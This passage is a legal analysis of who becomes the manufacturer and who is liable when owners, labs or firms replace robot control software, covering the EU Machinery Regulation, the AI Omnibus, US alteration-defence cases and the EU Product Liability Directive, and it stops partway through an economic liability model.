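Right-to-repair campaigners argue that buyers should control what they own. Nathan Proctor, who leads the campaign at the US consumer group PIRG, wrote after the 2024 copyright rule that companies use "a quirk in copyright law" to stop people from repairing their devices or choosing who services them, according to TechNation. Robot owners may also need access to close a security hole that the maker has ignored, or to keep a robot working after the maker stops supporting it. Access also lets students use a basic robot dog to study walking instead of paying for the research version.

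The usual safety objection to unlocking robots is that, unlike a ruined tablet, a ruined balance controller may injure someone other than the owner, such as a visitor who did not agree to the risk. The owner may also be unable to test the new software properly, and a family member who uses the robot later may not know about the change.

US copyright policy gives this reply only limited support. The repair exemptions cover locks on vehicles and medical devices, even though these machines can kill people, and the exemption for medical devices survived strong opposition from their manufacturers. However, repair normally returns a machine to a condition that its maker has tested, while a new balance controller may put it in a condition that nobody has tested. The distinction between repair and modification seems arbitrary for someone who wants a different app on a robot vacuum, but it makes more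 sense for a robot that can fall on people.

A maker could largely satisfy both arguments by locking only an independent safety layer and letting owners change everything above it. Owners would then need assurance, perhaps from an outside test laboratory, that the maker had not labelled ordinary features as safety functions to protect a price. Separating the safety layer is feasible for a vacuum or a light wheeled robot, but much harder for a humanoid, which depends on its balance controller for safety. A maker might reasonably lock that controller for everyone until it can supply an independent layer. Unitree can't easily justify such a lock on safety grounds while it sells the same access with the EDU version.

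## The EU Machinery Regulation: when a software change makes someone the manufacturer

EU law treats most robots as machines. From 20 January 2027, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive. Before a machine goes on sale or into use in the EU, its manufacturer must assess its risks, design it to meet a long list of safety requirements and put a CE mark on it. Anyone who later changes the machine in a way that meets a test in the Regulation normally becomes its manufacturer in law and must repeat this work, even if they changed only software.

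Dealers may keep selling robots that reached the market under the old directive before that date. The test for whether a change makes someone the manufacturer has no such exception, so it probably applies to a robot sold in 2025 and modified in 2027.

### Which robots it covers

The regulation defines machinery broadly, as linked parts, at least one of which moves, with a drive system and joined together for a specific application. Robot arms, robot dogs and humanoids normally fit this definition, but Article 2 excludes some machines.

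The Regulation excludes machinery "specially designed and constructed for research purposes for temporary use in laboratories". Whether a university can rely on this exclusion depends on how the maker designed the machine, not on who buys it. The exclusion covers a test rig that a laboratory builds for one experiment and then dismantles, but not a mass-produced robot that the maker also sells to warehouses. The Franka Research 3 is a harder case, because Franka Robotics sells it exclusively for research and development, but a customer can keep it running for years. The exclusion for military and police machinery is also limited to machinery "specially" designed for that purpose, so a robot dog that a police force buys off the shelf stays within the Regulation.

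Household appliances intended for domestic use fall outside the Regulation if EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them. Washing machines with Wi-Fi are an example in recital 18, part of the Regulation's explanatory preamble. A robot vacuum is almost certainly an appliance too, so the Regulation's test for who becomes the manufacturer does not apply to someone who rewrites its firmware (the previous section covers such consumer goods). A humanoid that folds laundry at home and carries boxes at work is not intended only for domestic use, and a robot dog that mostly performs tricks is not obviously an appliance.

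The Regulation does not cover aircraft, but it can cover a robot arm mounted on one. Drones and cars have their own rules, which later sections describe.

A machine that lacks only the software for an application its manufacturer foresaw still counts as complete, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the Regulation by shipping a robot without its application software. Recital 19 appears to make that software part of the manufacturer's conformity assessment.

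The rules differ for partly completed machinery, which cannot perform a specific application by itself and is intended only for building into something else. An industrial arm is typically in this category when sold without a tool. Its maker supplies assembly instructions and a declaration of incorporation. Whoever completes the machine is its manufacturer from the start, including a factory that builds a robot cell for its own use. The test for changes matters only when someone alters the finished cell. A legged robot that can walk under remote control when sold seems complete, although its maker might argue that walking is not yet a specific application.

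### What counts as a substantial modification

Under Article 3(16), a change is a substantial modification if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. Someone changes the machine, by physical or digital means, after it has gone on the market or into use.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
3. The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
4. The change requires either new guards or protective devices that the existing safety control system needs alterations to handle, or additional measures to ensure stability or mechanical strength.

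Loading a new control policy clearly meets the first condition. The second is the hardest to interpret and is covered later in this section.

The third condition requires comparing the new controller with the maker's. If the robot falls less often with the new walking policy, the change might not increase the risk at all. To show this, the modifier would need fall rates for both controllers, but there was no standard fall test when Prather and Keller wrote their report on humanoid standards. According to recital 26, repairs that do not affect compliance are not substantial modifications. This should protect an owner who restores a walking mode that a firmware update removed from being treated as the manufacturer.

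The fourth condition excludes some changes that most people would call dangerous. The table assumes that the maker did not foresee any of these changes and that each one increases a risk.

| Change | What it requires | Substantial? |
|---|---|---|
| A new policy moves an arm faster, and the cell needs a second scanner | A new protective device that the safety controller must process | Yes |
| A new policy moves an arm faster, and the existing scanner needs a longer distance setting | A new setting, with no added device | Probably not |
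| A new policy makes an arm reach further, and a fixed fence must move outwards | A fence that sends no signal to the safety controller | Probably not |
| A new, less reliable balance controller runs on a legged robot | A support frame or backup balance controller | Yes |
| A robot that carried towels now handles knives | Warnings, training or more distance from people | Probably not |

The wording on stability suits legged robots well, though the drafters seem to have had cranes in mind. A robot with a worse balance controller needs some other measure to keep it from falling on people. The knives create a serious new hazard but may not require either kind of protective measure.

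A modifier can't avoid becoming the manufacturer by leaving out the second scanner, because the test concerns what the change requires. Recital 26 is looser than Article 3(16) and refers only to "new significant protective measures", which might include moving the fence. However, a court can use a recital only to interpret an article, not to replace it.

### What the modifier has to do

Under Article 18, a person who makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties for the machine. If the machine is part of an assembly, the duties cover only the machines whose safety the change affects. The Cyber Resilience Act and the general product safety rules can limit a modifier's duties to the altered part, but Article 18 has no such limit for a single robot. Someone who replaces the balance controller may therefore have to take responsibility for a battery and gearboxes whose design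 documents they have never seen.

The modifier must first assess the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, then reduce them in the same order as under ISO 13482, with warnings last. They also write the technical documentation, carry out the conformity assessment, sign a declaration "on its sole responsibility" and attach the CE mark. They must keep the documentation for ten years, and must correct, withdraw or recall the machine if it turns out not to comply.

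An authority can request the source code or programming logic if it needs it to check compliance. The Regulation defines source code as something humans can understand, and the weights of a trained network hardly fit that definition. A modifier who bought a control policy from another company may have little besides the weights to provide.

For most machines, the manufacturer carries out the conformity assessment itself, through a procedure called internal production control. Annex I lists the exceptions. Machines in Part A always need assessment by a notified body, an authorised independent organisation. Those in Part B need it unless the manufacturer follows harmonised standards (officially recognised European standards) that cover all the relevant requirements. Neither part lists legged robots or industrial arms as such, so most people who modify them can assess their own work.

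The modified robot must also meet new software requirements. It must identify the software it needs to operate safely, collect evidence of any change to its software, legitimate or not, and keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. The log is only for demonstrating compliance when an authority asks, so an injured person may not be able to obtain it under this law.

Importers and distributors become manufacturers more easily. Under Article 17, they need only sell the machine under their own name or change it in a way that *might* affect compliance. Such a change counts even if the original maker foresaw it or it needs no new safeguards.

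Non-professional users who modify their own machines for their own use do not become manufacturers. This exemption is narrower than the one in the general product safety rules, which also covers changes that someone else makes on a consumer's behalf. Article 18 refers to a user's changes to "his or her" machine, so a friend who installs a walking policy on someone else's robot may not be exempt.

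### One robot, three users

Suppose a company sells a 35 kg two-legged robot with a CE mark and a joint-level interface. The company's risk assessment covers customers' own walking policies, but only while the robot hangs from a frame or walks inside an empty, fenced area. A university laboratory, a start-up and a hobbyist all load the same new policy, which makes the robot fall more often than the company's policy does.

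The university cannot use the research exclusion, because the company also designed the robot for other customers. But it doesn't need the exclusion. As long as the laboratory uses the frame and the fence, it is making a change that the maker foresaw, so it does not become the manufacturer. It still has an employer's duties towards its staff.

The answer could change if the university lets the robot walk among visitors at an open day. The maker foresaw the new policy only together with the fence, and without the fence the robot needs some other protection against falling on people. The university has therefore probably made a substantial modification, though it might object that it changed only the robot's location. It could instead treat the event as a demonstration under Article 4, which allows exhibitors to show a machine that does not comply. A visible sign must say that the machine does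 not comply and will not go on the market until it does, and the university must take adequate measures to protect people, which in practice means putting the fence back.

The start-up's position depends on what it sells:

- If it resells the robots under its own brand with the policy installed, it is the manufacturer under Article 17, whatever the robot's original maker foresaw.
- If it resells them under the maker's brand, it is still the manufacturer if the policy might affect compliance, and a new balance controller certainly might.
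- If its technicians install the policy on robots that a warehouse already owns, Article 18 applies. The robots will work near staff, which the maker's assessment did not cover, and they need new protection against falls, so the start-up becomes the manufacturer.
- If the warehouse downloads and installs the policy, the warehouse has carried out the modification and may become the manufacturer without realising it.

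In the last case, the start-up may have no duties under the Regulation. Software sold separately counts as a safety component if it performs a safety function and the machine can work without it or with an ordinary substitute. A program that slows the robot near people probably qualifies, but it is doubtful that a balance controller does, because the robot cannot walk without one. The warehouse can require the start-up by contract to carry out and pay for the assessment, but this does not change who is legally the manufacturer.

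The hobbyist has probably made a substantial modification too, but is exempt from a manufacturer's duties, even when guests are near the robot. The exemption might end if the hobbyist rents the robot out, since that is no longer purely personal use. The exemption does not protect the hobbyist from a claim by an injured guest, and the EU Product Liability Directive has separate rules for modifications (see the next section).

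### Did the maker foresee the change?

The hypothetical maker wrote down which changes it had foreseen, but real makers often publish an interface, some warnings and a disclaimer. If publishing the interface counts as foreseeing whatever customers do with it, a customer's control policy is never a substantial modification, and the maker's own risk assessment must cover it.

Good arguments support this broad reading. A joint-level interface exists so that customers can replace the software that moves the robot, and Boston Dynamics and Unitree both offer theirs for that purpose. Under recital 32, the maker's risk assessment should also cover software updates and developments foreseen when the machine goes on sale. Recital 31 makes the manufacturer solely responsible for conformity assessment, because the manufacturer knows the design best.

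The broad reading would be demanding for makers. The Regulation requires that neither connecting another device to a machine nor errors in the control logic lead to a hazardous situation. A wheeled robot with firm limits on speed and force could come close to meeting these requirements whatever policy it ran, but a G1 in debugging mode, with no balance controller running, could not. Where current technology does not allow a maker to meet every objective in full, the Regulation requires the maker only to get as close as possible.

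On the narrow reading, a maker foresees only the changes that its assessment covers. Publishing an interface shows that the maker expects new software, but not that it knows what the software will do. The definition of complete machinery uses "foreseen" in a similarly specific way when it refers to an application "foreseen by the manufacturer".

The Regulation also treats reasonably foreseeable misuse as a separate category. If expecting a change counted as foreseeing it, a maker that knew about jailbreaking would keep the responsibility for every jailbroken robot, and a maker that paid no attention to its customers would be better off. This reading would also leave many new control policies without any assessment, even though Article 18 is meant to require one when a change makes a machine significantly more dangerous.

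But the narrow reading, like the test in the general product safety rules, could reward a maker for leaving replacement policies out of its risk assessment. Annex III partly prevents this, because the maker must still account for foreseeable misuse when designing the robot and prevent abnormal use that would create a risk. A maker that ignores an obvious use of its own interface breaches these duties, even if a customer later becomes the manufacturer of the modified robot.

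The narrow reading fits the text better, mainly because it keeps foreseen changes separate from foreseeable misuse. The choice between the readings matters in only some of the cases above:

| User | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| University, using the frame or fence | Not the manufacturer | Not the manufacturer |
| University, robot walking among visitors | Not the manufacturer | Probably the manufacturer |
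| Start-up, reselling modified robots | Manufacturer | Manufacturer |
| Start-up, modifying a warehouse's robots | Not the manufacturer | Manufacturer |
| Hobbyist, for personal use | Not the manufacturer | Not the manufacturer |

The case for keeping the duty with the maker is stronger when the software comes from the maker's own app store. When Unitree distributes a user's boxing routine for its robots, it has planned for owners to install that kind of software and can inspect the file first. The installation would be hard to call unforeseen on either reading, at least for robots sold after Unitree announced the store. Under Recital 11, makers should also allow for consumers' lack of knowledge and experience.

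Boston Dynamics deals with the question by contract, requiring a conformity assessment from EU buyers of the Spot Arm. This makes sense if the buyer is completing or substantially modifying a machine. But if Spot and its arm are already complete for an application that Boston Dynamics foresaw, the company cannot use its terms of sale to transfer its legal duty to the buyer.

Official guidance does not yet settle when a software change makes someone the manufacturer. The European Commission is preparing a guide to the Regulation, but the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) described "slow progress" on substantial modification after two meetings. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission's expert group approved the first four chapters on 5 November. They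 cover protection against software corruption, seats and restraints, vibration, and overhead power lines, but not substantial modification.

The guide will not bind the courts. The European Commission confirms that the guide is purely supportive in the draft minutes of the *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). Member states warned at the same meeting, during a discussion of seat belts, that courts would ultimately follow the legal text. Companies can also consult industry guidance such as FME's *Transformation of machinery* (2024), from the Netherlands, which notes that the law is less explicit about the duties of owners than about those of manufacturers and employers.

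### Safety functions that learn

Products listed in Part A of Annex I need independent assessment by a notified body. The list includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform safety functions. It also includes machines with such systems built in, although the notified body then assesses only those systems. Someone who substantially modifies a robot may therefore need this assessment because of the software they installed.

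A learned policy falls under this rule only if it performs a safety function. A network that detects people and slows the arm performs one, and a learned balance controller probably does too, if Prather and Keller are right that balancing is part of a humanoid's safety system. A policy that picks parts from a bin under a separate monitored speed limit does not perform a safety function.

The meaning of "self-evolving" is less clear. The term fits a policy that keeps learning on the robot much more clearly than one with fixed weights, but developers usually train the policy beforehand, and its weights don't change until someone installs a new version. Recital 55 exempts software that cannot learn or evolve and is programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A network with fixed weights no longer learns, but nobody programmed its behaviour line by line. Recital 54 justifies the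 stricter procedure partly by these systems' opacity and dependence on data, which are concerns with fixed weights too.

The guide's drafters have not agreed on this chapter either. In April, the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group reported a "wide variety of positions" on AI safety functions, and IBF Solutions says the draft still lacked full approval in October.

The answer determines whether the start-up with the walking policy can assess its own robots or must pay a notified body. A laboratory with one modified robot could use unit verification, in which the notified body examines that machine. Either could largely avoid the problem by moving the safety functions into a conventional independent safety layer, although this is harder for a balancing robot than for an industrial arm.

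The regulation also sets stricter design requirements for self-evolving systems. These systems must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and it must always be possible to correct the machine to keep it safe. Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety decisions and keep it for a year. A policy that sorts any object on a table could meet the first requirement only if its manufacturer had defined the task carefully.

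### The AI rules that moved into machinery law

The EU's AI Act would originally have applied its requirements for high-risk AI directly to machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this on 27 July 2026 to avoid overlap with the Machinery Regulation. It moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's first annex, so most of those requirements no longer apply to machines directly. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules the Commission adopts under powers granted by a law.

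The delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028. According to the Department for the Economy (2026) in Northern Ireland, they must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data governance, technical documentation, quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, will each have two months to object, which can be extended by two more. The law sets no date for a first draft, and it is unclear whether the Commission has begun writing one.

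Until the new machinery standards exist, manufacturers can rely on the AI Act's harmonised standards to show compliance with the AI requirements, but those standards are also late. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards in the meantime and to take account of the state of science and technology.

The AI Act still determines which AI systems in machines are high-risk. Under Article 6(1) as adopted in 2024, the system must be a safety component or itself the regulated product, and the product must need independent assessment. The dispute over "self-evolving" can therefore affect whether the new AI requirements apply, as well as which assessment procedure is used. The Commission published draft guidelines on classification in May 2026, but they create no new obligations (Ahmadi and Haas, 2026).

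The Omnibus also narrowed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. An AI system now performs a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks, which excludes systems meant solely for automation or convenience. industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial trade unions, argues that this weakens the definition. A provider might describe a walking policy as automation, but the definition still includes components whose failure endangers people, and a balance controller that fails on a 35 kg robot can endanger people nearby.

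Worker and digital-rights groups objected most strongly to the move itself. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) calls it a "dangerous carve-out for industrial AI". The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) said the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplicate paperwork, according to EAKL's *AI Omnibus deal weakens worker safety protections* (2026). industriAll Europe asked whether any evidence showed that the original arrangement burdened manufacturers disproportionately. In *AI Omnibus risks creating dangerous regulatory loopholes and weakening consumer protection* (2026), the consumer organisation BEUC welcomed the decision to keep toys and medical devices under the AI Act but regretted the treatment of machinery.

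Two ETUC officials, Ståhl and Romani (2026), object in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that workers may have to wait until August 2028 for the protections. But the Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's own requirements for high-risk AI in products to that date, so leaving machinery in Section A would not by itself have protected workers sooner. The stronger objection is that the Commission still has to write the requirements for machinery, while the AI Act's already exist. If the Commission misses the deadline, there will be rules for high-risk AI in toys but not in industrial robots.

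The Machinery Regulation's existing rules on software security and self-evolving safety functions do not depend on the delegated acts. Some industry associations wanted to postpone these rules too, but the ETUC opposed this in CEN-CENELEC's *‘Don’t Stop Me Now’*. The European Commission told its expert group in April that it did not expect to endorse a delay to the security rules, and the Omnibus did not postpone them. A start-up that substantially modifies a robot in February 2027 will therefore have to protect the robot's safety software and record changes to it. If it substantially modifies a high-risk system after the delegated acts apply, it may also have to document how another company trained the policy.

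## Injury lawsuits: who pays when modified software causes harm

Someone who modifies a robot can become its manufacturer under the Machinery Regulation, but courts decide who compensates a person the robot injures under liability law. In the United States, much of this law comes from rulings on older machines, including a plastic-moulding machine and a meat grinder. The EU has rewritten its liability rules to account for software, and the new rules take effect in December 2026.

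### Calo's argument about open robots

Ryan Calo, a US specialist in technology law, described the problem in *Open Robotics* (2011), before many people owned a programmable robot. He calls a robot closed if it has one function, runs only its maker's software and gives the owner no way to alter it. An open robot has no fixed function, runs other people's software and accepts new hardware.

Liability is fairly simple for a closed robot, such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner, because one company supplies both the hardware and the software. If a Roomba hurts a pet's tail while cleaning, the owner knows to sue iRobot. But some owners have reprogrammed Roombas to re-enact *Frogger*, a video game about a frog crossing a busy road. If one of these modified Roombas caused an accident, iRobot could argue that the owner had misused or altered it.

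The maker of an open robot can't easily use misuse or alteration as a defence, because a robot with no set task is hard to misuse and the maker sold it for customers to alter. Calo adds that a court might count the ease of alteration against the maker. The fact that nobody could have predicted a particular customer's program doesn't help the maker much either, because liability may only require the maker to have foreseen the general type of accident.

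Personal computers are just as open, but people rarely sue Microsoft when Word loses a document. US courts protected the industry partly through the economic loss doctrine, which limits buyers who have suffered no physical harm to the remedies in their sales contracts. In 1994, for instance, a federal appeals court rejected Transport Corporation of America's claim against IBM over a failed disk drive. The doctrine does not apply to bodily injury, and courts have allowed lawsuits over a faulty navigation chart after a fatal plane crash and over computer-controlled radiation machines.

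An open robot is as unpredictable as a PC, but its maker lacks the PC industry's legal protection. Calo expected the first victims to include elderly and disabled people, who make sympathetic plaintiffs. He also expected the robot's maker to be the richest defendant. Even lawsuits that the maker would win cost money and bring bad publicity, so investors might prefer closed robots.

Fifteen years later, Unitree, AgiBot and Boston Dynamics all sell robots that customers can control joint by joint, so fear of lawsuits has not led every manufacturer to lock its robots. That fear may still have shaped the terms of sale. Boston Dynamics licenses joint-level access separately and prohibits unstructured use in homes, where Calo expected the most sympathetic plaintiffs.

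### Selective immunity and owner insurance

Calo proposed that Congress protect the makers of open robots from lawsuits over how owners use their robots, what third-party software they run and what hardware they add. Under his proposal, if a downloaded gardening program made a robot break a neighbour's fence, neither the owner nor the neighbour could sue the robot's maker.

The maker would remain liable for an unmodified robot running its own software, and for harm caused entirely by careless design. In doubtful cases, the injured person would have to show that the problem clearly lay in the design. Authors of robot software would get no immunity, because a program usually has a purpose and its author can better foresee what might go wrong.

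Two US laws served as models. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) protects websites from most lawsuits over what users post, and the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (2005) generally protects gun makers when other people misuse their guns. Congress had also shielded makers of small aircraft in 1994, but Calo thought such a broad shield would also protect makers of carelessly designed robots.

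Neither model is a close match. A defamatory post cannot physically injure anyone the way a robot can. The firearms law concerns criminal or unlawful misuse, while Calo's immunity would also apply when an owner uses the robot lawfully and carefully.

Immunity also weakens a maker's incentive to make its robots safe. Calo replies that makers would remain liable for their own designs and would still worry about regulators and customers. He also notes that scholars dispute how much product liability improves safety. His reply is more convincing for a robot vacuum than for a humanoid. With immunity, a humanoid maker that left out an independent safety layer would rarely pay damages for a fall, because the customer's walking policy would have contributed to the harm.

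An earlier blog post, Calo's *Robotics & The Law*, opposed total immunity for makers and suggested a further protection for harm caused by safety features. This would at least protect a maker whose robot hit someone while its backup controller was lowering it.

Victims might also go unpaid, since few owners could afford to pay a large claim. Calo therefore suggested that owners carry insurance, with premiums based on the robot's strength, mobility, autonomy and intended use, and on whether it would be near children, pets or strangers. A small entertainment robot would need little cover, while a security robot patrolling a car park would need much more.

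An owner can buy cheap insurance for a dancing robot and install a boxing routine the next day. Calo conceded that open robots keep changing, but thought imperfect insurance would be enough because the robots then on sale could cause little damage. His examples were two home robots weighing 5 and 8.3 pounds. A 35 kg (77-pound) humanoid weighs about nine times as much as the heavier one. An insurer could make cover depend on the installed software, but it would need a reliable way to check it.

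Calo meant the immunity to be temporary, until standards and experience could guide the courts. Calo feared that if courts worked out the rules case by case instead, one large award to an early victim would scare off investors. Existing cases about altered machines give some idea of what courts might do.

### When an alteration protects the maker

US product liability is mostly state law, and New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, has decided several important cases on altered products. Gerald Robinson, a 17-year-old machine operator, injured his hand in a plastic-moulding machine after his employer had cut a hole in its safety gate. He won at trial, but the court dismissed his claim in *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co* (1980). It held that a maker is not liable if someone substantially alters a product after it has left the maker's control and the alteration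 causes the injury.

The court rejected Robinson's argument that the maker could have foreseen what the employer did, holding that foreseeability is irrelevant when someone deliberately bypasses a built-in safety feature. An owner who unlocks a robot to remove its speed cap does much the same thing, so the robot's maker would have a strong defence in New York.

Workers' compensation pays injured employees without proof of fault but usually bars them from suing their employer. This gives them a reason to sue the robot's maker even when the employer modified the software. For example, a warehouse worker hurt by control software that the warehouse installed might sue only the robot's maker and the software's developer.

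The alteration defence can fail if the safety feature was badly designed. In *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc* (New York Court of Appeals, 2014), a farmer had removed a worn-out plastic shield from a post-hole digger and not replaced it. The machine later caught a 16-year-old girl's jacket and severed her arm. An engineer testified that the shield was inadequate because it had failed after two to three years of normal use.

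The jury awarded about $8.8 million. It put 67% of the responsibility on the companies that made, distributed and sold the digger, 30% on the farmer and 3% on the girl's stepfather, who was operating it. The Court of Appeals upheld the result. An obstacle detector that stops a robot every few minutes for no reason raises a similar problem, because owners will predictably switch the detector off.

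A different exception matters more for robots sold with joint-level access. Under the New York case *Birriel v F.L. Smithe Machine Co., Inc*, the defence does not apply if the maker purposely built the product "to permit or encourage its use without a designed safety feature". A debugging mode that switches off the balance controller seems to fit this description, if Prather and Keller are right that balancing is part of a humanoid's safety system. A maker that publishes the button combination for that mode would struggle to argue that pressing the buttons altered the product. The injured person would still have to prove that the design was not reasonably safe.

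Other states can be harder on makers. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), if an injured person in California shows that a product's design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the product was not defective.

### The duty to warn about alterations

A maker that is not liable for its design may still have had a duty to warn users. In 1993, 17-year-old Luis Liriano lost a hand and part of his forearm in a meat grinder after the grocery store that employed him had removed the guard. Hobart, the maker, had sold the grinder in or before 1961 without a label warning people not to use it unguarded. It began putting such labels on new grinders in 1962.

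New York's Court of Appeals ruled in 1998 that a maker can be liable for failing to warn even when an alteration rules out a claim about the design. Bowbeer and Killoran (1999) explain in *Liriano v. Hobart Corp* that a federal appeals court then decided that an obvious danger does not remove this duty. A new worker can see that a meat grinder is dangerous but may not know that a guard exists. The court also let the jury infer that a warning would have prevented the accident, unless Hobart, the grinder's maker, could show otherwise. The jury had assigned 5% of the responsibility to Hobart and 95% to the store, and in a partial retrial a jury assigned a third to Liriano, the injured worker.

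Bowbeer, a lawyer at the manufacturer 3M, and Killoran, a law firm partner, called the ruling an unfortunate expansion of the law. They pointed out that Liriano could not read English and that a different warning label had already disappeared from the grinder. Another label probably would not have saved Liriano's hand.

Their criticism is weaker for robots. Unlike the grinder's maker, a robot's maker can display a warning in the owner's language every time someone switches off the balance controller, and can use a software update to add that warning to robots already sold. A warning also makes it easier to blame a user who goes ahead anyway, but a visitor nearby won't see it.

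### When the dangerous part comes from someone else

A robot's maker can also argue that the policy was another company's product. US law generally protects the supplier of a non-defective component that someone else builds into a dangerous machine. Calo cites *Jones v. W+M Automation* (2006), where a factory loading system caused a head injury and a New York court dismissed the claims against companies that had supplied only non-defective parts. Faegre Drinker's *A Component Part Supplier’s Duty to Warn* adds that such a supplier normally has to warn only about the risks of its own part.

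This rule suits a company that sells joint motors, or perhaps an industrial arm without a tool. The maker of a humanoid could argue that the whole robot is a component of the customer's system, but that is hard to reconcile with selling it as a robot that can already walk when it is delivered.

In *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court considered products that need a dangerous part. Several companies had sold the Navy pumps, turbines and other equipment that required asbestos, which the Navy often added itself. Two veterans developed cancer, and their families sued the equipment makers. The court compared three rules that lower courts had used and chose the middle one by 6 to 3. The last column applies each rule to a robot that has its own walking software and a joint-level interface.

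| Rule | When the maker must warn about someone else's part | Must the robot's maker warn about customers' policies? |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeability | It could foresee that people would use the part with its product | Yes, because it invites them to |
| "Bare-metal" defence | Never, if it did not make, sell, distribute or install the part | No |
| *DeVries* | Its product requires the part, it has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous, and it has no reason to think users will realise this | Doubtful, because the robot also works without them |

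The robot's debugging mode fits *DeVries* better than the robot as a whole does, because the mode is useless without a customer's controller. Even so, a maker could reasonably expect a robotics laboratory to know that a robot running an untested walking policy may fall over, but could not expect the same of someone who installs a motion from an app store.

*DeVries* binds courts only in maritime cases, so state courts may choose another rule. Part of its reasoning also fits robots poorly. The Supreme Court thought that the maker of the main product usually understands the dangers of the combined product better than the maker of a part does. But a robot's maker may know nothing about a customer's control policy, and the policy's author may know little about the robot's motors.

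### What a disclaimer can do

Disclaimers in robot manuals and sales terms cannot take away a bystander's right to sue, because the bystander never agreed to them. In the US, they might not bind an injured buyer either. Calo notes that courts readily enforce software disclaimers when a buyer has lost only money or data, but can refuse to enforce unconscionable (grossly unfair) terms when someone is hurt. EU law is stricter, as the next part explains.

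A contract can still decide who ends up paying. If a robot running a university's control policy injures a visitor, Boston Dynamics' terms may require the university to cover the claim. But the visitor doesn't have to sue the university first, and the university's promise protects Boston Dynamics only to the extent that the university can pay.

A disclaimer may also serve as a warning. If it states that the robot will collapse when the user stops the balance controller, the maker can cite it in a case like Liriano's. A clause that only makes users responsible for "all consequences" does not warn them of that danger.

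### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. It applies to products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed this date from 9 December. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. If a country is late, an injured person generally has to rely on that country's existing law, because a directive does not by itself create duties for private companies.

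The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. Contracts cannot limit or exclude this liability towards the injured person. The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, but not damage to property used only for professional purposes, such as warehouse shelving.

Software counts as a product under the directive, so a company that sells a walking policy is a manufacturer even if it has never handled a robot. The directive exempts free open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This exemption covers a hobbyist who publishes such software, although national negligence law may still apply.

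A manufacturer is liable for defective components within its control, including those it allows others to add. Unitree supplies the routines in its app store, so if a defective boxing routine from the store makes a robot dangerous, Unitree is liable as the robot's manufacturer. Liability is less clear when a manufacturer sells a joint-level interface. Selling one shows that it accepts customers' control policies in general, but it has not approved any particular policy. Unless it also distributes the policy, the manufacturer probably has the better argument against liability.

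The definition of control also includes the ability to supply software updates. Read literally, this could keep an internet-connected robot within its maker's control even after an owner has replaced the software. Courts will more likely hold the maker responsible for its own updates and for failing to issue necessary ones. A maker that did not fix a known security flaw could then be liable if a stranger used the flaw to take over a robot and hurt someone.

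A business that substantially modifies a robot outside the maker's control and then supplies it to others counts as its manufacturer for liability purposes. For most robots, the Machinery Regulation's test determines whether a modification is substantial. The modifier is not liable for defects in parts that the modification did not affect. A start-up that replaces the balance controller could therefore avoid paying for a battery fire, even though the Machinery Regulation may make it responsible for the whole robot's conformity.

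The result is less certain for a warehouse that installs a new policy on its own robots. The directive applies to a modifier who then makes the robot available or puts it into service. "Putting into service" means the first commercial use of a product that was not previously on the market, and these robots were already on the market. However, the legal information service DataGuidance reports that a product substantially modified through a software update can count as newly made available or put into service. If the warehouse wrote the policy itself, a simpler argument is that it is the software's manufacturer, because software is a product and the warehouse developed it for its own use and put it into service commercially.

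The table shows the likely results when a faulty policy injures a visitor and the robot itself has no defect.

| Whose policy was running | Robot's maker | Policy's author | Whoever installed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A routine from the maker's app store | Liable | Liable if it supplied the routine commercially | Only for carelessness |
| A free, non-commercial open-source policy on a hobbyist's robot | Probably not liable | Not liable under the directive | Only for carelessness |
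| A policy bought by a start-up that resells the modified robots | Probably not liable | Liable | Liable as the robot's manufacturer |
| A warehouse's own policy on its own robots | Probably not liable | The warehouse, as the software's manufacturer | The same warehouse |

The robot itself may well be defective. In deciding whether it is, a court must consider the robot's foreseeable use and the foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to connect to it. Suppose a customer's faulty control policy makes a robot break a visitor's arm, and a court decides that the robot, which has a joint-level interface, should have had an independent torque limit. The maker and any other liable companies can each owe the visitor the full amount. Only the visitor's own fault can reduce that amount, so the maker cannot reduce its liability by blaming the customer's policy. It may, however,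 be able to recover some of the money from the other liable companies.

If the maker is outside the EU, the company that imports the robot is also liable. A European reseller that imports Chinese humanoids therefore needs to know which interfaces the robots have, and may want insurance.

### Making the maker pay when everyone was careful

Some accidents happen even though the operator was careful and no one can prove the robot was defective. To cover these, Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, propose a "manufacturer residual liability" rule, under which the manufacturer pays if both the operator and the victim took proper care. If only one of them was careless, that person bears the cost. If both were, the result depends on the country's existing negligence rule.

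They model the total cost to society as

C = (w z / r) p(x, y) L + w x + z y + r

- C is the total cost of accidents and precautions.
- w is how much the operator uses the robot, and z is how much the victim does whatever exposes them to it.
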